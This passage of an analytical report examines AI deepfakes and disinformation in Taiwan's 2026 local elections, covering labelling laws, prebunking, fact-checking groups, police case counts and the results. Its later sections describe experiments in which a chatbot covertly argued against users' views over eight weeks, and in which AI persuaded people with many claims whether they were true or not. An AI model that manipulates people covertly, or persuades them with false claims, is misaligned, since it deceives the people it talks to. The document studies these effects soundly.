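The compulsory AI label that Chin proposed for political imitations is appealing because police would no longer have to decide whether something is funny. They would check for a label, and a satirist who had added one would know his legal position. The requirement would have been a small burden for Wei, since he was not hiding who had made the video.

Fan Chen-chia, a part-time university professor, proposed a wider set of rules in a July column. He distinguished between parody, posing as someone else, and impersonation that distorts an election. He wanted the justice ministry, the police and the digital authorities to write common guidelines on all three, and makers of political AI videos to keep records of how they generated them. He considered selective enforcement a bigger danger than deepfakes. Common guidelines would at least let satirists compare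 their treatment with other people's.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required people who deploy deepfakes to disclose that AI made or altered them, while South Korea requires generative AI services to label what they produce, 陳曉鳴 wrote. In the EU, obvious satire still needs a disclosure, but not one that spoils the work. Taiwan would probably want a similar allowance, because a spoken warning every few seconds would ruin a thirty-second sketch.

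Covert operators would ignore a disclosure law, so it would mostly help resolve domestic cases. That would still be useful, because police could spend less time on signed parodies and more on anonymous forgeries, and fewer voters would suspect them of working for the government.

### The Californian comparison

A federal judge blocked both of California's laws on election deepfakes, AB 2839 and AB 2655. AB 2839 let people sue over deceptive fakes. The challenge to it began with a video much like Wei's, a mock campaign advertisement for which Christopher Kohls cloned Kamala Harris's voice. The law allowed labelled parody, but the label's lettering had to be at least as large as any other text in the video. The judge objected that such a label could fill the whole screen and obscure the joke.

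That objection is more to the label's size than to having a label, so it leaves room for something like Chin's proposal if the notice is modest. The ruling against AB 2655, the law on platforms, is less relevant to Taiwan because it rested on an American statute. California's appeal was still pending before the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, when Lin wrote on 1 October. American rulings do not bind Taiwanese judges, but Lin notes that Taiwan borrowed much of its free-speech doctrine from American constitutional law. A Taiwanese satirist who faced a fine over a missing label would have good reason to cite those rulings.

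## Warnings to voters and independent fact-checking

Labels and police findings help only if they reach the people who see the fake. Two other defences don't require police to decide what people may post. Taiwan tries to prepare voters in advance, and independent groups check suspicious messages for anyone who asks.

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a method of deception before they meet it. On 20 October 三立新聞網 reported that security officials were promoting prebunking to build the public's "immunity" to Chinese influence.

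The medical comparison comes from inoculation theory in psychology. According to the theory, people who have seen a weakened example of a trick should be better at resisting the real thing. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation* (Harjani, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) recommends three ingredients: a warning that someone may try to mislead you, an explanation of how, and a small, harmless example. Google's Jigsaw unit, the University of Cambridge and the BBC's development charity produced the guide together.

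Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital affairs minister, says in remarks published by archive.tw that the government's prebunking exposes tactics rather than particular false claims. This is an advantage with deepfakes, because a lesson about cloned voices also applies to future recordings.

### What officials predicted in 2026

In early April, the NSB said it expected China to use deepfakes to spread disputed content, publish false opinion polls and set up illegal betting rings, according to IANS's *China set to interfere in November elections* (2026).

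Deepfakes appeared, but the NSB's warning about them was hardly a prediction, since the "noxparable" videos that 洪 describes had been circulating since May 2025. Invented polls also appeared, and were on the police list of common election disinformation. In October, the NSB was still calling betting a suspected method. The bureau was therefore right about two of the three methods, but this is weak evidence of China's role, because anyone in Taiwan can fake a poll or clone a voice.

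The forecast was also weak as prebunking because it named the methods without explaining how voters could recognise them. For example, it didn't include advice to check whether a poll gives its sample size and whether the polling company exists.

In October an unnamed official gave a more specific warning, predicting deepfakes, fake accounts and targeted disinformation in the Taipei mayoral race, according to webindia123's *China suspected of planning disinformation campaign to influence Taipei mayoral election* (2026). The official reasoned that Beijing had lost some of its older channels. The Interior Ministry had dissolved an association for Chinese spouses in May, and in August a court had sentenced Xu Chunying, a former officer of the association, to seven years in prison for offences that included acting under Beijing's direction to influence Taiwanese politics.

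Within four weeks, Puma Shen's campaign had reported two fakes and fact-checkers had exposed the drug video. But Shen was already one of the main targets of the "noxparable" network, so the official may have been describing something under way. Nobody has shown publicly that China made the two fakes his campaign reported.

#### Rumours that come back at every election

False claims about voting are much easier to predict. 李 (2023) found in *2020-2022台灣選舉不實訊息趨勢回顧(下)* that they were the most common theme in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's election checks from 2020 to 2022. Some made voting sound so complicated that people might not bother.

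Election rumours recur with small changes. Before the 2025 recall votes, people claimed that the election commission was using invisible ink and that the DPP had replaced transparent ballot boxes with paper ones to cheat. Some of the rumours had circulated and been disproved at earlier elections, according to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *An Analysis of False Information Surrounding the Taiwanese “Great Recall” Vote*. The center thought the claims were produced locally, and they targeted both sides.

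Prebunking looks most useful here, because officials can explain how the ballot boxes work weeks ahead, without knowing who will spread the rumour or accusing anyone. The center did something similar when it published *TFC’s ‘Misinformation Playbook’ against election disinformation* (2022) about a month before the 2022 local elections.

A good explanation of vote counting also helps voters judge misleading material that nobody foresaw. In January 2024, a widely shared video showed an election worker entering a vote in the wrong candidate's column. Fact-checkers found that the video was selectively edited and that voters at the polling station had spotted her error, Taipei Times reported. Viewers who knew that the public can watch the count had a reason to ask what happened next.

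### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known field test, which ran short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Within a day, some viewers answered a question asking them to identify a technique, as did a comparison group who had not seen the videos. Watching a video improved recognition by about 5 per cent on average.

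That is a small gain, but extending it to millions of people costs little. The test measured whether people could recognise a trick, not whether they believed a rumour about a candidate, forwarded it or changed their vote.

The effect can also fade. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), Maertens and colleagues had people play either Tetris or a game about producing fake news, then rate the reliability of headlines. When the researchers retested players regularly, the benefit lasted at least three months. Without regular retesting, it was no longer statistically significant after two months. The experiments were small, with fewer than 200 people in each, but the result suggests that reminders help the effect last.

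By that standard, the NSB's April forecast came far too early to protect anyone in November on its own. The police reminder on 18 November was better timed for the final days, but many cases had already occurred. 張 reports that police took up 39 election disinformation cases in September and 62 in October, the highest monthly figure of the year.

The most relevant experiments on rumours about voting come from the United States and Brazil. Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, found that telling people in advance about election safeguards raised their confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud. One of the experiments suggested that the facts about safeguards accounted for most of the effect, and that adding a warning about misinformation did not help. If this holds in Taiwan, explaining clearly how officials count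 ballots would help more than another warning that Beijing plans to interfere.

Evidence from Taiwan is less direct. GIJN credits prebunking, among other methods, with helping to repel disinformation in the January 2024 election. That may be right, but there is no comparison group to test it against. *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024), a report for the research group IORG, recommends regular public opinion surveys to establish a baseline and measure the effect of foreign manipulation. The same surveys could show whether the warnings were working.

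### From a suspicious message to a verdict

The police reminder directed voters to the Taiwan FactCheck Center, Cofacts and MyGoPen, which work in quite different ways.

The Taiwan FactCheck Center, which two media organisations founded in 2018, is the most like a newsroom. Its staff choose a doubtful claim that a reader sent in or that they found through their own monitoring, look for the original source and data, and interview experts. They then publish a report with a verdict such as "false" or "partly false". Since 2019 Meta has also paid the center to check Chinese-language posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, the center explained in January 2025. Many users whose posts Meta had removed blamed the center, which said they were mistaken.

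Cofacts began in 2017 as a chatbot on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app. A user forwards a message to the bot, which searches a public database for similar text. If it finds a match, it returns volunteers' replies to that message. Otherwise the user can submit the message, and any volunteer can write a reply, cite sources and mark the message as false, true or a matter of opinion. Cofacts has no chief editor, so one message can receive replies that disagree.

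Cofacts also shows an AI-written clarification as soon as somebody flags a message, according to Tang. The clarification serves until a volunteer reviews the message. It should work well for a familiar scam or an old rumour about ballot ink, but it is much less useful for a newly leaked recording.

MyGoPen, whose name sounds like "stop fooling me" in Taiwanese, started as a blog in 2015 and now answers individual questions through a LINE account. Its founder, Charles Yeh, says AI speeds up comparison, identification and translation, while people still verify the claims, according to a Taipei Times article by Duncan Barron, an American voter protection specialist. The group handled up to 3,000 claims a day before the 2024 election. Most were presumably repeats that staff could answer from the group's database, since nobody could research that many new claims a day by hand.

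The fact-checkers' most prominent case in the 2026 campaign was the drug video of Shen. A single famous clip is easier for them to handle than many different ones, since one report can answer everyone who asks about it. According to the Global Taiwan Institute's *On the Front Line of Foreign Influence*, Summer Chen and Mary Ma of FactLink told a 2025 event that AI-made disinformation is often easy to debunk, but that its quantity makes the impact difficult to contain.

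Ministries publish corrections too. In 2019 the premier set a standard that each correction should appear within an hour and have a title of at most 20 characters, a text of at most 200 characters and two pictures. Yu argues that officials should never treat these corrections as fact-checking. A ministry that denies a food scandal may be telling the truth, but voters need to know that it is also defending itself.

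### Why private LINE groups are hard to reach

Researchers can read the posts on a public Facebook page, see how many people shared them and look for the accounts that posted first. People outside a private LINE group can do none of this. Officials and fact-checkers learn of a rumour there only when a member passes it on, and even then they usually do not know how many other groups have it.

In mid-October a deepfake video about Liu Chien-kuo, a candidate in Yunlin County, spread through local chat groups. It insinuated that he had relationships with several female politicians, SETN reported. County prosecutors opened a case and told people not to make, forward or believe such material. They could threaten the video's maker with prison but had no way to send a correction to everyone who had watched it.

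A member of the group where a rumour spread has to be willing to post the correction there. That may mean contradicting an uncle or a neighbour in front of thirty others, and many people would rather say nothing. Before the 2020 election, the government tried to make this less shameful with a campaign that compared disinformation to a virus anyone can catch, according to Melbourne Asia Review's *How Taiwan is trying to defend its democracy from mis/disinformation*.

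A chatbot called Auntie Meiyu spares members of a group chat the embarrassment of correcting each other. It compares their messages with known rumours and posts the correction itself. But someone has to add it to the group, and the other members have to accept software that reads their conversation. It also cannot correct a rumour that no one has checked.

Private groups also make the police statistics harder to interpret. Facebook and Threads dominated the cases that 林 reported. They may have been the main channels, but they are also where police and campaign staff can look.

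### Who pays the fact-checkers

Taiwan's civic groups have long relied on international donors instead of the state. In a June 2026 article in the Taipei Times, Tom Wilson, a public governance practitioner based in Taipei, argued that this has protected their independence and partly shielded them from party disputes over Chinese interference. It has also severely limited their growth.

Fact-checkers' independence matters because the government is often a party to the disputes they assess. If the Ministry of Digital Affairs paid a group's salaries, the KMT would have good reason to question a verdict that favoured a DPP candidate. Foreign funding also invites suspicion, especially American funding in a dispute about China, but foreign donors are not running in the elections.

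Foreign donors can withdraw their funding, however. Wilson notes that global funding cuts in 2025 forced the Asia Fact Check Lab to close. The lab belonged to Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, so a budget decision in Washington removed a source of fact-checks for readers in Taiwan.

Meta's payments carry a similar risk. In January 2025 the company said it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, but it left those in other countries in place for the time being. The Taiwan FactCheck Center has faced complaints about opaque finances and unfair choice of topics. Its commercial contract with Meta gives it a customer with its own interest in the results, although this does not prove bias.

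Wilson thinks more fact-checking and better prevention both require significant government support. Yu also wants more support, but through independent funding structures and without official control. A fund with fixed multi-year grants, which ministers could not cancel after an unwelcome fact-check, would come closest to satisfying both. It would be difficult to get the DPP and KMT to agree on who should run it.

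### When warnings make people doubt the truth

A voter who hears every week that recordings may be fake could start to distrust real ones. Experiments give this worry some support. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, found that warnings made people more likely to think a political video was fake, even when it was real, and did not make them better at spotting manipulated videos.

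Politicians can benefit from such doubt by dismissing true reports as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested American adults' reactions to real scandals that politicians falsely dismissed as misinformation. The denials won back some support among people who had read about the scandal, but not among those who had seen it on video. The researchers ran those tests before convincing fake video became common, so video may now offer less protection.

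These were American survey experiments, and they don't show how many Taiwanese voters rejected something true in November. Taiwan's warnings were also more partisan than a researcher's neutral paragraph. The DPP told people to distrust sudden revelations before the vote. On 10 November the KMT's legislators held a press conference whose title accused the government of relying on dirty tricks. There they listed things to watch for, including deepfakes, fake polls and impostor accounts, as 鄭's *國民黨團提選舉十大注意事項* (2026) reports. A loyal supporter of either party could take the advice as permission to disbelieve anything that hurt their side.

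A foreign operator may want to create general distrust. Kuo Shih-chieh, deputy head of the National Police Agency, said on 4 November that false posts unrelated to the election had increased significantly in 2026, many from overseas internet addresses. Chew reported that Kuo thought the posts were meant to make people doubt the government and the democratic system. Officials could add to that doubt by warning about everything.

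Voters still need warnings, because people who have never heard of voice cloning are easy to fool, but the warnings can be narrower. Yu advises politicians to avoid unfounded accusations of foreign interference and to keep the subject out of ordinary party competition. Officials can also tell people where to find reliable information, as the police did when they referred voters to the election commission for polling times and places.

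## What happened in the election and whether interference changed votes

The fakes and false accounts of 2026 mostly attacked the DPP, and on 28 November the party doubled its number of mayors and county chiefs. Nobody knows how the DPP would have done without the attacks, so the result does not show that they failed.

### The results

The KMT won 11 of the 22 mayoral and county posts, down from 14 in 2022. The DPP won 10, up from five, and an independent kept Hsinchu City. Sondagio's compilation of the results, *Taiwan 2026 local elections* (2026), puts the DPP at 48.0 per cent of the vote across all the races and the KMT at 46.9. The DPP had last won the island-wide vote in local elections in 2014, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s ruling DPP concedes Taipei race, gains key cities* (2026).

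The DPP took six posts from the KMT, the biggest of them Taichung, and lost the islands of Penghu. That left the six big cities evenly split. The KMT kept Taipei, New Taipei and Taoyuan, while the DPP added Taichung to Tainan and Kaohsiung. In *Taiwan's opposition keeps control of Taipei in local elections*, an Associated Press report by Wu (2026), Chen Shihmin, a political scientist at National Taiwan University, called the overall result a modest victory for the DPP. The KMT's chair, Cheng Li-wun, bowed in apology for the result.

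In Taipei, Chiang Wan-an beat Puma Shen by eight points, 53.74 per cent to 45.69. Shen started as a long shot and gained support by promising to plant more trees and make the city government more responsive. The Straits Times' *Taipei mayor re-elected in tight race; opponent Puma Shen concedes defeat* (2026) credits him with an innovative campaign but says that Chiang kept the city's older, more conservative voters. Wu adds that local concerns such as social welfare mattered more than they do in presidential elections. These factors could explain the result without deepfakes, and the DPP has evidently lost Taipei without them before, having last won the city in 1994.

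Two races were extremely close, with margins of 173 votes in Yunlin County and 357 in Hualien County. The CEC confirmed all 22 winners on 4 December, the day a court recount began in Hualien. The Yunlin recount was due to start on 7 December.

Liu Chien-kuo of the DPP, the subject of the October deepfake about relationships with female politicians, won Yunlin, pending that recount. Chen Su-yueh, whose campaign had complained of a faked video in September, won Changhua for the DPP by more than five points. Ko Chih-en, whom some of the "noxparable" videos had flattered, lost Kaohsiung by seven. So two of the three best-known targets won and the candidate flattered by videos lost, but four races provide very little evidence about cause. The DPP already held Kaohsiung, for example, and Ko would have been the underdog with or without the videos.

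### Whether a last-minute fake appeared

No damaging fake of a candidate is publicly known to have reached a wide audience in the final days before the vote, though the DPP had predicted that somebody would release one days or hours beforehand. The best-known fakes came earlier. The fake of Liu spread in mid-October, Meta removed the cloned voice of Shen on 5 November, and fact-checkers had exposed the drug video by 8 November. In the biggest deepfake story of the last week, the BBC and The Reporter exposed the "noxparable" network.

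There may have been smaller cases. Police have not said when the sexual images of a candidate first appeared, and a fake about a village chief could have circulated in a few private LINE groups on the Friday night without any journalist hearing of it. With some 19,100 candidates running, someone very likely tried something in the last two days.

The defences may have helped keep the end of the campaign quiet. The warnings may have deterred forgers, or forgers may have lost their accounts when Meta closed thousands of them. But they may also never have planned a last-minute surprise. The people behind "noxparable" had already chosen to release videos steadily over 18 months, which depends less on luck than a single perfectly timed release. Either way, the fast removal system was never tested in public as the DPP had feared.

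### What the police counted

The Interior Ministry published its election totals on 3 December. Police had taken up 316 disinformation cases and sent 188 of them, involving 249 people, to prosecutors. They also counted 21 deepfake cases, 13 of which fell under the election law, though the 21 may be requests for examination rather than confirmed fakes. Even if all 21 were deepfakes and were among the 316, they would make up only about one in fifteen of the disinformation cases.

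The number of cases rose as the vote approached. Going by the figures in 張's report, there were 109 cases from January to August, or about 14 a month. Police then took up 39 in September, 62 in October and 41 in the first 16 days of November. The total later reached 316, so another 65 cases were added between 17 November and 3 December, and the pace probably rose again around polling day.

張 reports that by mid-November police had already counted nearly 80 per cent more cases than at the last local elections in 2022. It is unclear whether this compares all cases or only online ones, which made up two-thirds of the total. If it compares all cases, there were about 140 in 2022.

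Police cases could have increased even if the amount of disinformation had stayed the same, so the 80 per cent rise is not a reliable measure of how much disinformation grew. A false post becomes a police case only if somebody recognises it as possibly illegal and reports it, and an officer then decides to open a file. Each of these steps became more likely between the two elections. The legislature passed the deepfake provisions in 2023. In 2026 the National Police Agency told every police department to set up a disinformation team, and the government spent months telling people to look out for fakes. Candidates also learned that they could attract press coverage by reporting fakes to the police.

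The count also leaves out false posts that nobody reported. One would expect it to rise before any election, with or without foreign involvement, because people argue more about candidates during a campaign.

#### Nine cases of foreign interference

Police sent nine cases of foreign interference, involving 47 people, to prosecutors. SETN published the figure alongside those for other election offences:

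| Type of case | Cases sent to prosecutors | People |
|---|---|---|
| Vote-buying | 312 | 1,712 |
| Illegal election betting | 227 | 258 |
| Disinformation | 188 | 249 |
| Election violence | 79 | 103 |
| Foreign interference | 9 | 47 |

On these figures, foreign interference made up about one per cent of the cases, and vote-buying was 35 times as common. Vote-buying is also much easier to prove, because the buyer has to meet the voter and hand something over. Most of the people police can arrest are in Taiwan. Chew reports that all 193 suspects in the disinformation cases sent on by mid-November were Taiwanese. Kuo Shih-chieh of the National Police Agency told reporters it was hard to determine whether the disinformation came from China, since the people responsible use VPNs and similar tools. An operator in Fuzhou who never enters Taiwan is unlikely to appear in the table.

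The nine cases are also far fewer than the roughly 100 suspected cases the NSB mentioned in October. Some of those may have been dropped, while others may still be open or may have reached prosecutors through another agency. With an average of five people per case, the nine look more like organised trips or payments than anonymous posting, but the totals do not show what the cases involved and are not a count of AI operations.

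The cabinet went further than the police figures. It said it had noticed Chinese state media using social media and information manipulation to intervene in the election, 林 reports. That statement does not show whether the alleged intervention worked.

### Why the result can't settle the question

The DPP's share of the vote rose by 6.5 points compared with 2022, but that result can't show whether interference changed votes. If the fakes reduced the party's share by half a point, for example, it would have risen by seven points without them. The party may also have lost some votes because of the fakes and gained others from voters who resented the interference. Beijing imposed sanctions on Shen and opened an investigation into him, which may have frightened off some supporters but also made him better known.

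Comparing the result with 2022 doesn't help much, since that was the DPP's worst local result in years and some recovery was likely. In August, Zhu Fenglian, the Chinese spokesperson, had mocked the idea that a DPP defeat would prove interference. By the same logic, a DPP gain cannot prove that there was no interference or that it failed.

The margins at least show how large an effect interference would have needed to change a winner. To close the eight-point gap in Taipei, about one voter in 25 would have had to switch from Chiang to Shen. The fakes could together have cost Shen that many votes, but this is unlikely given what researchers know about political persuasion. In Yunlin, where more than 300,000 people voted, 87 people changing sides would have reversed the result. A deepfake could easily move that many, but so could bad weather or a candidate's rude remark, and nobody could identify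 which had done it. The candidate whom the known deepfake attacked came out ahead.

### What a valid test would need

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps: a voter has to receive a message and then accept it. Both steps matter equally to the total effect. As an invented example, suppose that a fifth of Taipei's voters saw the drug video of Shen and that one viewer in a hundred switched from Shen to Chiang because of it. That would move 0.2 per cent of all voters and widen Chiang's lead by 0.4 points. With the same audience, one viewer in five would have had to switch for the video to account for the whole eight-point margin.

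Researchers don't know how many voters saw any particular fake in the 2026 campaign, or how many changed their votes because of it. View counts don't show how many voters saw a fake, and only the platforms have records that come close.

Even with those records, simply comparing viewers with everyone else would mislead. Platforms show political videos to people who are predicted to watch them, and people who enjoy a video of Lai in a McDonald's uniform are already less likely to vote DPP. The two groups would therefore vote very differently even if the videos had changed nobody's mind. Researchers would need viewers and non-viewers who were alike beforehand, preferably because chance decided who saw the video. Removals might create such groups by accident. If Meta took down a network at noon, people who usually open Threads in the morning would have seen its last posts, and people who usually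 open it in the evening would not. These groups would still differ, but much less than fans and non-fans.

The researchers would then have to find out how people voted. Because the ballot is secret, they would need either to survey the same voters before and after the campaign or to match results from individual polling stations to local exposure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point difference in the DPP's vote, a survey that simply compared two groups would need about 39,000 people in each. Knowing how people intended to vote beforehand would reduce that number, but an ordinary poll of 1,000 people would still be far too small.

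Nobody has published such a test for the 2026 election. The next best evidence comes from experiments on persuasion elsewhere.

### Hidden persuasion over eight weeks

The experiment that most closely resembled covert influence appeared two days before the vote. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

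Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because people who use chatbots in ordinary life don't have to sit through an argument.

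The difference is probably because people seldom ask a chatbot about economic policy, and a request for a recipe or help with an email gives it few chances to raise the subject. An operator running a fake Taiwanese persona has the same problem. To keep the account believable, the operator has to post about food and pets for months and can slip in politics only occasionally. In this respect the result applies fairly well to such accounts, and it is a reason to expect their effects to be small.

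In other respects, the experiment is a poor guide to the election. A chatbot talks to one person at a time, whereas a group of fake accounts can make an opinion look popular, and some people may follow what seems to be the majority. The chatbot in the experiment also argued about a policy, while the drug video presented a shocking claim about a person as fact. A voter who believed the video would have had a much stronger reason to change their mind than someone who had read a few remarks about tax. In Yunlin, a shift of one point would be more than enough to change the result.

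### AI against champion debaters

The results for open persuasion are much more alarming. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

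| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for hours. None of the human persuaders matched the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the AI raised over three times as much extra money as professional fundraisers did.

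The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and it mattered little whether the claims were true. The people reading them mostly could not tell true claims from false ones.

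#### What carries over to posts and short videos

Neither a short video nor a two-line comment on Threads has room for the 37 or so factual claims that the AI made in an average conversation. Making that many claims is what made the AI more persuasive than a good human persuader, so these results are weak evidence that an AI-written post is more persuasive than one written by a competent propagandist. AI would still let the propagandist produce many more posts.

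Posts can persuade people who read them, though. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study also led by Hackenburg, found that conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a single written message from the same AI. Its figures imply that the written message alone moved opinion by about seven points. But the participants had agreed to read the message, while on a phone it would compete with everything else in the feed.

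Opinions about policies are also easier to change than votes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) cites research in which campaign advertisements moved people's choice of candidate by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Conversation may also change votes more than advertising does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) describes experiments during American, Canadian and Polish election campaigns in which talking to an AI changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements usually do. The risk in Taiwan would therefore come mainly from fake personas that hold long private conversations with voters, because researchers can't easily see those conversations.

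Simon considers getting voters' attention the main obstacle. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, once the price of reaching people is included. The saving is useful but modest because AI lowers the cost of producing arguments, not of reaching an audience. Simon also notes that tailoring messages to people's attitudes and demographics did little to make them more persuasive, which weakens the DPP's warning about "precise targeting". Targeting could still help an operator decide whom to contact, such as undecided voters in a close county.

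The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about material from the spring of 2026, but much less so about a fake released on the Thursday before a vote, because its effect would need to last only two days.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive in the real world as in the laboratory, campaigns and intelligence agencies would be using it and the results would be visible. He finds no evidence of this so far. The argument is convincing for large effects. If AI material had taken ten points from the DPP in November, the party would have gained more than 16 points in four years without it, which is hard to believe. The argument is weak for an effect of half a point, because nobody could have detected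 one.

### Old divisions and new tools

Many people who study disinformation in Taiwan think the technology matters less than the quarrels it is used to exploit. *Fabricating the Facts* (Schneider, 2026), a report for the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, draws on interviews with Taiwanese fact-checkers, analysts, teachers of digital skills and officials. Schneider identifies two main weaknesses: Taiwanese politics is highly polarised, especially over China, and commercial social media reward posts that make people anxious or angry. AI makes false material cheaper to produce, but he found it was "not yet a major factor" because simpler methods still worked.

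His examples show that a rumour can do damage with little technology. In 2018 a typhoon stranded Taiwanese travellers at an airport near Osaka, and a false story spread that China's consulate had rescued them while Taiwan's diplomats did nothing. Taiwan's representative in Osaka, Su Chii-cherng, killed himself after days of abuse. In late 2023, two months before the presidential election, posts claimed that the government would admit 100,000 Indian men and endanger Taiwanese women. The authorities noticed suspiciously similar wording in many of the posts. The rumour may well have had organised help, but it spread because of existing prejudice and worries about safety.

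Taiwan's foreign ministry funded the fellowship behind Schneider's research, and most of his interviewees work against disinformation. If anything, that gave everyone involved a reason to make AI sound more dangerous, so their restraint is fairly persuasive. The bigger limitation is that the report came out in February, before most of the 2026 campaign. Interviews with experts also can't show how voters responded. By November, AI videos were reaching audiences large enough that "not yet a major factor" no longer seemed to describe what people saw, though it may still be correct about what changed their minds.

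Eric Hsu of Doublethink Lab says in TaiwanPlus' *How Authoritarian Countries Target Democracies Like Taiwan Online* that influence operations pick up domestic issues because a democracy already has conflicts to inflame. Using these issues makes the operations' effect harder to measure. If a fake account repeats a complaint about food safety that thousands of real people are making, no survey can show how much of the anger the account caused.

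### Distrust as the goal

Some researchers think these operations have a purpose that vote counts don't measure. *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026), from the American think tank FPRI, argues that Chinese-controlled bots are meant less to promote one pro-China story than to turn Taiwanese people against their government. On this view, China hopes that a society that trusts nobody will be less willing to fight.

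The idea is plausible, but it can be made to fit any result. A DPP loss can be explained by saying the interference worked, and a DPP gain by saying the real aim was distrust. The content also only partly fits the theory. An operation meant to discredit democracy in general would attack both big parties, but the "noxparable" videos attacked the DPP and flattered some KMT candidates. While the DPP is in government, though, damaging the party is much the same as damaging trust in the government. An operation that continued in the same way under a KMT president would be much better evidence for the theory.

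Regular surveys of the kind Yu recommends could at least measure distrust, especially if pollsters questioned the same people each time and compared heavy users of the affected platforms with others. Without them, the only evidence about distrust is a few hints from November. Turnout was about 65 per cent, so voters had not obviously given up on elections, though nobody knows what turnout would have been without the posts urging people to stay at home. Shen conceded on election night and told his supporters to trust Taiwan's democracy, according to The Straits Times. In the two closest counties, the dispute went to the courts.

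Yunlin may be the harder test of that trust. On 3 December Taiwan's public broadcaster reported that three bags of unused ballots had gone missing there and that searchers had found two of them, while a voter list was still missing. This happened days before a recount in a county decided by 173 votes. Anyone who wanted to claim that the election was stolen could point to a real event, even though losing paperwork is not fraud and the ballots had not been cast.
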